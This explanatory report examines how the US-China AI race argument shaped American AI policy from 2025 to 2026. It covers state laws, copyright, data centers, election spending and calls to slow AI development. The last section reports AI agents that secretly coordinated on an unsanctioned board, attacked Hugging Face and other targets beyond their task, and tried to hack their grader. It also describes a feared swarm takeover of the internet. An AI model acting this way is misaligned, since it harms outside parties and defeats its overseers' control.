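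Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led support for the provision in the Senate. He had told a hearing that month that America must beat China. He wanted to follow the Clinton administration's policy of leaving the young internet largely unregulated, which he credits for American companies' large lead over European ones. The 1990s are a good precedent for light federal rules but a weaker one for banning state rules, because states did regulate internet companies as the industry grew.

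Senators were passing the bill under special budget rules that need only a simple majority but exclude most provisions unrelated to money. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, requiring states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money to stop enforcing their AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban.

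Cruz then needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The two agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, concluding that the deal did not protect children, artists and conservatives against large technology companies. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment removing the provision.

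That vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, as did senators who had been ready to support it a day earlier. It does show that almost no senator would go on record for the moratorium after it had lost its majority. Cruz continued to use the race argument. On the Senate floor, he listed China among those who hated the moratorium, along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

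### Narrower laws and the executive order

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by Li and other scholars to suggest better rules. Wiener used its work to write SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The plan must cover how the company guards its unreleased models' weights. The law does not require the shutdown switch or yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though some industry groups still opposed it.

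Newsom's veto and his later signing are easier to explain by what the two bills demanded than by worry about China. DeepSeek's R1 came out between the two decisions, so American politicians were probably more worried about China in September 2025 than a year earlier. If that worry had been behind the veto, Newsom should have been less willing to sign the new bill.

In November 2025, Republican leaders in Congress were again looking for a way to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump endorsed the effort with a simple version of the patchwork argument, saying that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard. Congressional leaders considered adding the provision to the annual defense bill but left it out.

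Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that describes the country as in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers burdensome. It also threatens to withhold some broadband money from states that keep those laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the effect depends on judges, Congress, and how much states need the money.

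In the order, Trump also asks his advisers to draft a federal law to replace state AI laws, except those on child safety. He used the race argument against state laws in general but conceded child safety, the one subject on which Blackburn had held out.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later, after changing it to follow California's law closely. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember who was running for Congress, co-wrote it.

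### Defending state laws with the race and without it

Some defenders of state AI laws accept that America is in a race with China and argue that the laws help it win. Their most concrete example is preventing model theft, because a stolen model helps China directly, however one defines winning. California's SB 53 only partly supports this argument, since it requires companies to describe their security but sets no minimum standard.

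Newsom defended SB 53 by saying it would build public trust. Trust matters to the AI race if winning means getting AI widely used, which is how the Trump administration has defined it. In a University of Pennsylvania poll reported in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade. It is unclear whether SB 53, a reporting law most people have never heard of, would change their minds.

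Other defenders warn that a disaster could turn the public against AI and set the industry back, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is often said to have done to nuclear power. That comparison is imperfect because rising costs had cut orders for new reactors before the accident. The argument also depends on the rules preventing such a disaster, and requiring disclosure may not be enough.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted the race argument more openly than most opponents of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a New York Times essay in June 2025, he sympathized with the fear that state rules might weaken America against China, and he called for strong export controls. But he thought the ban was far too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and he proposed a federal transparency standard.

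Many other defenders did not argue about China. The Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers. The attorneys general were concerned about fraud, fake intimate images and other consumer harms that their offices handle. Parents' groups wanted to keep chatbots from harming children. They did not have to show that a state law would help America win, because in their view a state may protect its residents even if that burdens companies.

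Arguments that rejected or ignored the race seem to have influenced more votes in 2025. Blackburn, whose withdrawal brought down the deal, cited concern for children, artists and conservatives. Greene cited states' rights. The House margin was one vote, so hers had been decisive, although Republican leaders could have kept it by dropping the provision. Defending state laws by appealing to the AI race was more common among former defense officials and AI executives. This defense may have reassured lawmakers that opposing the moratorium was not soft on China, but that effect would be difficult to detect in a vote.

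### Illinois and the companies' change of position

In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the California and New York laws. Axios reported that Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, described the approach as "reverse federalism", in which states lead by passing matching laws. If enough large states agreed, Lehane said, "you would de facto create a national standard."

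OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. Lehane's comment shows how states can avoid a patchwork without preemption by copying one another's laws. The leading companies still said they wanted one federal standard, but they could accept a shared state standard while Congress did nothing.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California's SB 1047 also included yearly audits, but California dropped them from its own law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported the Illinois bill. The two bills differ in other ways, and OpenAI had objected to much more than the audits, but its support for SB 315 makes it hard to argue that yearly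 audits alone would give China the lead in AI.

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests". The White House postponed a planned order on AI safety. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). That is a much shorter period than the House voted for in 2025. The draft has not become law.

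### The money behind the campaigns

While OpenAI was supporting a state law in Illinois, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against state AI laws in general. Brockman and his wife, Anna, are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

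Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. When it started in August 2025, with about $100 million, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported its April 2026 announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But WYSU (2026) put the amount raised at just over $75 million in June, when the network had spent $23.5 million, according to OpenSecrets, which tallies federal filings. Part of the gap may be money that donors had promised but not yet given.

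Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for other states, and committed tens of millions of dollars to them. It also funds the American Edge Project, a nonprofit that ran advertisements in 2025 telling Americans they were in an AI race with China. The nonprofit's chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Nonprofits of this kind do not have to disclose their donors, so their spending on AI is harder to trace than a super PAC's.

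The opposing network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic stipulated that its own gift could not be spent on elections. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the gift can cover the group's other costs while the group raises election money elsewhere.

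The two networks fought hardest over Bores, the New York assemblymember, in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counted three AI-focused groups and put the total spent for him at nearly $19 million. Leading the Future's early advertisements hardly mentioned AI and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts in immigration enforcement, even though a Palantir founder had donated to the network.

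Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future beat the candidate it opposed but did not get a member of Congress friendlier to its position. Its campaign may still have scared other state legislators away from writing similar laws. Fortune (2026) concluded soon afterward that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

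AI super PACs grew cautious after that. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending in the 2026 elections had gone to contested general election races. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the larger figure of $250 million in some election coverage includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

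### What the midterms changed

In the November 3, 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House, giving them control of all of Congress from January (Associated Press, in MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026).

Among candidates in competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 helping the Republican Laurie Buckhout win a House primary, but she then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against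 Buckhout, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its record was mixed. In Colorado it spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost. In Alabama it had spent $960,000 to get Rhett Marques, a Republican, through a primary, but he also lost. Stan noted that most Republicans backed by either camp lost. If voters had been choosing mainly between strict and light AI rules, the candidates backed by Public First should have done better than the others, whatever their party.

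Broader discontent explains most of the election result. Exit polls found that half of voters saw the election as a rebuke to the president and three-quarters were unhappy with the country's direction, according to the Reuters report *Democrats capture Congress in sweeping setback for Trump* (Ax, Layne and Lange, 2026). AI did matter in some places. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger at data centers with helping Democrats, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. But opposition to a data center is mostly about power bills, water and noise, so it is weak evidence of whether voters want yearly audits of frontier models.

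AI companies' money also seems to have had little effect on the general election. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left, enough to keep supporting candidates, and its donors can easily give more.

For state AI laws, control of Congress matters more than any single election contest. Republicans could not pass a ban on state laws when they held both chambers, and Democratic leaders have even less reason to pass one without federal rules to replace those laws. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. Amodei wants any such law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Trump can veto the bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New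 Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the likely veto as an opening for a light federal law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

If Trump and the Democrats cannot agree, the California, New York and Illinois laws will stay in force unless courts strike them down. Companies would still have to follow state rules, but the rules for frontier models would be much more alike than the fifty conflicting laws they had warned about.

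## Copyright, data centers and what AI companies asked for in 2025

Companies used the race argument for one policy at a time in the fights over chips and state laws, but in early 2025 they had a chance to use it for all their requests at once. President Trump had ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in it. This gave people who wanted something from the government a reason to explain how it would help America dominate.

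### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI (2025) sent fifteen pages on March 13 over the name of Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and took DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked it for every proposal. There were five requests, each with a reason taken from the race:

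- OpenAI wanted Congress to free companies that joined a voluntary federal testing program from state rules on frontier model security, such as those in California's vetoed SB 1047. Lehane argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- On exports, OpenAI would have kept the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but with more countries in the top tier and no caps on how much computing power a country could buy. Otherwise, Lehane warned, China would press its own AI on countries that need its money for infrastructure.
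- OpenAI wanted the government to defend companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted works, because Chinese developers would use those works whatever American law said.
- For data centers, it wanted tax credits, loans, faster permits and a program of power lines as ambitious as the 1956 act that built the interstate highways. If America moved slowly, Lehane wrote, investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.
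- OpenAI wanted federal agencies to approve and buy AI products faster and to pay for custom national security models, because the Chinese government had set ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military.

A state would indeed struggle to enforce a safety law against a Beijing laboratory that posts its model weights online and has no American office. The warning about investors is weaker, because American export rules kept the best chips out of China, so investors had few good places there to finance advanced data centers.

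Lehane's main complaint about government purchasing was that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three months in the private sector, with no clear evidence that the extra time protects government data. The race argument adds almost nothing here, because the delay would be worth fixing even without competition from China. OpenAI also suggested criteria for a faster route, including that a company be incorporated in the US and have its own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would have qualified easily, but a small firm building on someone else's model would not.

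Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled". DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and the submission's main evidence for the charge is that Chinese law can compel the company to hand over data or alter its models. That risk is real, but it applies to any company in China. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek for customers.

### What Google and Anthropic asked for

Google filed its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) on the same day. The company also asked for a federal override of state laws on frontier models, legal protection for training on copyrighted works, more power for data centers and faster government purchasing. It wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of "a global AI competition", but named China only when discussing patents. Google worried that foreign companies, some of them Chinese,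 could use wrongly granted American patents to block American AI.

Google argued that without access to copyrighted works, developers would face long and unpredictable negotiations with the owners of the data. It made much the same request as OpenAI without predicting a Chinese victory.

Google's other requests also matched its business interests. It objected that the Diffusion Rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, which include Google. It also asked the government to fight anticompetitive licensing and bundling by "legacy" software suppliers, apparently meaning Microsoft. In the same weeks, Google was asking the Justice Department not to break up its search business.

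A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had used the race argument mainly to ask for restrictions. It expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to keep that technology from China. It asked the government to stop Nvidia from selling H20 chips to China. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered because smugglers could use such orders.

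Anthropic also cited the race in arguing for safety testing. Its tests had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It therefore wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It also wanted the government to help laboratories guard their models, since one theft could undo much of what the chip controls had achieved.

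Anthropic's plan for staying ahead of China left out both copyright and preemption, so it did not include the protection OpenAI called essential. Whatever the reason, Anthropic can't have been indifferent to copyright, because authors and music publishers were suing it over its training data.

### What the Action Plan granted

Trump's advisers published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, under the heading "Winning the Race". It matched some of the companies' requests closely and left others out:

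| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exempt companies in a voluntary federal program | Override laws on frontier models | Not raised | No override, but less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules |
| Exports | Keep the tiers, drop the caps | Lighter rules for cloud companies | Tighter chip controls | Sell allies the full American stack, enforce controls on adversaries |
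| Copyrighted training data | Protect access | Protect access | Not raised | Not addressed |
| Data centers | Subsidies, permits, power lines | Power lines and permits | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land |
| Government purchasing | Faster approval, custom models | Faster approval, easier switching between suppliers | AI wherever staff process text, images, audio or video | Access for every employee whose work could benefit |
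| Security testing | Voluntary partnership | Voluntary evaluations | Strong government testing | Government tests in partnership with developers |

The companies got more of what they asked for on data centers than on any other issue. OpenAI had asked for categorical exclusions, which let a type of project skip a full environmental review, and the White House proposed new ones for data centers. It also proposed a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act and told agencies to find federal land to build on. Trump signed an order on data center permits the same day.

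The submissions may have shaped the details, but the administration had wanted faster building since January, when Trump declared a national energy emergency. On purchasing, officials were also already loosening Biden-era rules on federal use of AI. They added a requirement that language models sold to the government be free of "top-down ideological bias", which none of the three companies had requested.

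Anthropic also got much of what it had asked for on testing. The Plan assigned model evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute that Anthropic had wanted to preserve. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but that America still needed strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. The administration had begun to allow H20 sales again that month.

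The White House gave OpenAI and Google much less than they wanted on state laws. The Senate had just rejected the moratorium, and the Plan accepted that states could pass "prudent laws". The Plan also omits OpenAI's copyright request.

### Training on copyrighted works

Copyright lets authors stop others from copying their work. Fair use is an exception that allows some copying without permission or payment. American judges decide fair use claims case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Developers usually copy whole books and articles to train a model. They argue that they do this to learn patterns of language, which is very different from republishing the text. Writers and publishers reply that the models compete with them and that the companies could buy licenses.

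OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." Losing fair use was plausible. A month earlier, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, could not claim fair use for training on material from Westlaw, a competing service. It was the first American ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (2025).

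Without fair use, American companies could still get the data, but they would have to pay for it, as OpenAI was already doing through licenses with news publishers such as the Associated Press and News Corp. OpenAI's claim is more convincing as an argument about scale. A model learns from millions of works, many of them by people who are hard to find, and the penalties for wrongly relying on fair use are enormous. The publishers suing OpenAI over news articles assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The law normally sets a minimum award of $750 for each infringed work that qualifies, so a complete defeat could cost OpenAI more than $8 billion if all of them qualified.

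Some support for OpenAI's position came from outside the industry. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Emory University law professor Sag (2025) wrote that a ruling against fair use would contradict precedent and sound policy, and urged the government to be ready to act if courts ruled that way.

More than 400 actors, musicians and film executives, including Ben Stiller, Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, objected in a letter to the White House in March 2025. They said that OpenAI and Google had plenty of money to pay for what they used. In passages quoted in TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*, they also appealed to American power, writing that entertainment supports 2.3 million American jobs and is the basis of the country's "soft power abroad", and that AI leadership must not come at its expense. The jobs figure measures the industry's size,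 not how much it would be harmed by AI companies training on its work without payment.

Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers and once ran the U.S. Copyright Office, used the race argument to defend copyright. In Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), she argued that strong copyright and paid licensing would serve American interests because good AI depends on good writing. This is plausible over decades, if authors who cannot earn a living stop writing. It does not address OpenAI's concern about the next few years, because the books needed for training already exist.

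Pallante praised the Plan for leaving copyright alone. A few hours after its release, Trump told an audience of technology executives that paying for every article or book was "not doable". A transcript from the free-market think tank IPI, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, records his race argument: "China's not doing it." He said America had to be able to play by the same rules, but added that a company still cannot copy or plagiarize an article. However, China's 2023 regulations for public chatbots require developers to respect intellectual property in training. People outside China cannot easily tell how strictly officials enforce this.

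Officials then told Politico that the courts should decide. Two days before the speech, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their work without consent. The bill has not become law. Hawley had earlier proposed banning nearly all AI trade with China, so he evidently did not think that being tough on China required free training data.

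### What judges and officials did with the claim

Federal judges in California had issued two rulings on AI training the month before. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win, and called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He wrote that if companies needed the books as badly as they claimed, they would find a way to pay for them.

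Anthropic's settlement offers some support for Chhabria's view, since the company went on to release some of the world's best models after paying. But the payment settled piracy claims and did not buy the right to train. Few startups could have afforded it, so a general duty to pay for training might leave American AI to the companies that are already largest.

In a draft report in May 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that some AI training would be fair use and some would not, and that supporting both the AI and creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI. Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report was released. Democrats linked the dismissal to the report, but Trump had also just fired the Librarian of Congress, who had appointed Perlmutter.

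In 2026 the Justice Department told the New York judge hearing the news organizations' case that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. OpenAI had asked for roughly this in 2025, when it urged the government to intervene in lawsuits that threatened "pro-innovation principles". The news organizations replied that the companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles, Law360 reported in *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The judge had not ruled by early November, when Rijo reported that OpenAI was citing twenty supporting briefs, including the government's.

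In March 2026, Ross also told the appeals court reviewing Bibas's decision that AI training is connected to national security, Law360 reported. Ross had built a search tool for lawyers and closed in 2021, so its own training data can hardly matter to a contest with China. Jahner (2026) explained in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the case also differs from those against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic because Ross's tool did not generate text and competed directly with the service it had copied. The appeals court heard the case in June.

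### Data centers and the 2026 ballot measures

The race argument is stronger when it concerns electricity. The United States leads in chips, but chips need power, and China is adding it much faster. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the main near-term limit on expanding AI infrastructure. Anthropic predicted that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and warned that companies might move abroad for power, exposing their models to theft. In the Plan, the White House promised to "Build, Baby, Build!" and contrasted stagnant American capacity with China's rapidly growing grid.

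People who live near the proposed sites mostly object to higher utility bills, heavy water use and air pollution. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane acknowledged part of this problem, noting that power lines can take ten years or more, partly because the parties have to agree on which customers will pay higher bills for them. OpenAI treated this disagreement as a delay to shorten, but it is the main question for households. A national need for more power doesn't settle whether AI companies or their neighbors should pay for it.

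Some supporters of data center construction have blamed China for the opposition to it. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project accused Chinese propagandists of "running a co-ordinated push" to stop Americans from building data centers. He said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it", Transformer reported. Meta, which funds the project, is building some of the largest data centers in the country. Kelly's quoted remarks include no evidence that Chinese propaganda changed residents' minds, though Chinese accounts may well promote the subject, as foreign accounts do with many American disputes. Residents' complaints about their power bills can also be accurate even if Chinese accounts repeat them.

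In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The results probably exaggerate national hostility to data centers, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, but they show that the opposition went far beyond a few activists. A voter could want America to lead in AI and still prefer that data centers be built somewhere else. One town's refusal has little effect on the country when another town will accept the project, but dozens of refusals could slow construction.

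The faster permits that the companies won in 2025 do little about this. Federal environmental review mainly affects projects that need federal land, money or permits. Local governments zone most private sites, and state regulators oversee most electricity rates. Building on federal land would give local voters less control, but the data centers there would still need power and water, often from grids and rivers that nearby towns use.

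## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In September 2026, two months before those local votes, the heads of the leading AI laboratories began asking for a slowdown themselves. They called it pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Several of them had spent years telling U.S. policymakers that America had to stay ahead of China, and they now had to explain how it could do that while slowing down.

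### The summer before the essay

Anthropic had already raised the idea in a June report, writing that a worldwide slowdown in cutting-edge AI would "likely be a good thing", according to Philstar (2026). But it thought a real pause would require several major companies, above all in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check, because if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

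Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to the board and discovered it only after the break-in. Anthropic disclosed that its own test models had also hacked other organizations.

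By the end of July, staff at the AI labs were calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

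The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is a game theory problem in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. AI labs are in this position if each would rather keep going whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The first post had 172 million views within about a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic and was staying at the company, replied that Coxon was right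 about what people at the labs believe. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mok (2026) noted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that such estimates are individual judgments with no agreed method behind them.

Four days later, on a Saturday morning, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public before 2027 because it had too much safety work to do. Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who writes about technology policy, thought the replies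 came so quickly they almost seemed coordinated, and cautioned that the leaders had large financial and political interests as well as fears.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing position. The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and that this progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members and tried to hack the program grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the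 entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The essay also explains why Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Amodei compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei now believed that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

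The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
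3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what other companies did. It offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. A regulator backs those supervisors, but METR can only publish its findings.

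The evaluators matter for the other steps because an agreement to slow down does little if a company can secretly break it. A rival cannot see how fast another laboratory is training its next model, but an evaluator working there might. No American laboratory has an equivalent arrangement in Beijing, so verification gets much harder at the third step.

### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." In a passage on China that two critics quote at length, he argued that American companies may slow down, but that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he warned, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. Those projects would then risk the loss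 of control that American companies were preventing. If they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This reasoning treats America's lead as time available for safety work. If American laboratories are nine months ahead, they can spend up to nine months on it without falling behind, and any policy that lengthens the lead gives them more time. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reported that Amodei therefore recommended keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on unauthorized distillation and strengthening security at AI companies. Anthropic had previously asked for all three as ways to win. In the September essay, they are also ways to gain the time that pacing would use.

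Amodei wanted a year or two of extra time, which is about the lead that Anthropic had forecast for America in 2028 under tighter export controls. Without tighter controls, Anthropic forecast almost no lead. People who care mainly about safety therefore have a reason to support export controls even if they don't particularly want America to win.

The idea of controlling AI through hardware has a similar history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the proposal that governments restrict computing hardware to control AI development. The proposal first became popular among people working on AI alignment, and China only gradually became the main target. It could in principle have applied to any developer, including an American one, that got too far ahead of its safety work.

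Using the American lead as time for safety work has practical problems. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, and estimates depend on what people count. The House committees already doubted that America was six months ahead in hacking, the ability Amodei feared most after the Hugging Face attack. If Chinese companies kept going while American companies used nine months of the lead on safety, the Americans would have no lead left to use for the next generation of models, which might be more dangerous. Amodei's third step is supposed to solve this, because the lead would not shrink if China also slowed down. But the harder Washington works to hold China back, the less reason Beijing has to agree to a slowdown.

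### The race argument against slowing

President Trump answered the next day at a golf resort in Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and "whoever wins AI, wins." He added that the United States could put guardrails on the technology, but that "negative forces," whom he did not identify, were warning of dangers that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

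Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made a fuller argument on CNN that Sunday. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He said losing would threaten every American, so he preferred that technology companies take the lead in making AI safer. Six months earlier, he had told the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together lawmakers and technology investors, that "we have to move at the speed that victory demands" and that the window for American leadership would not stay open indefinitely. In the same speech, he promised to regulate "only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026).

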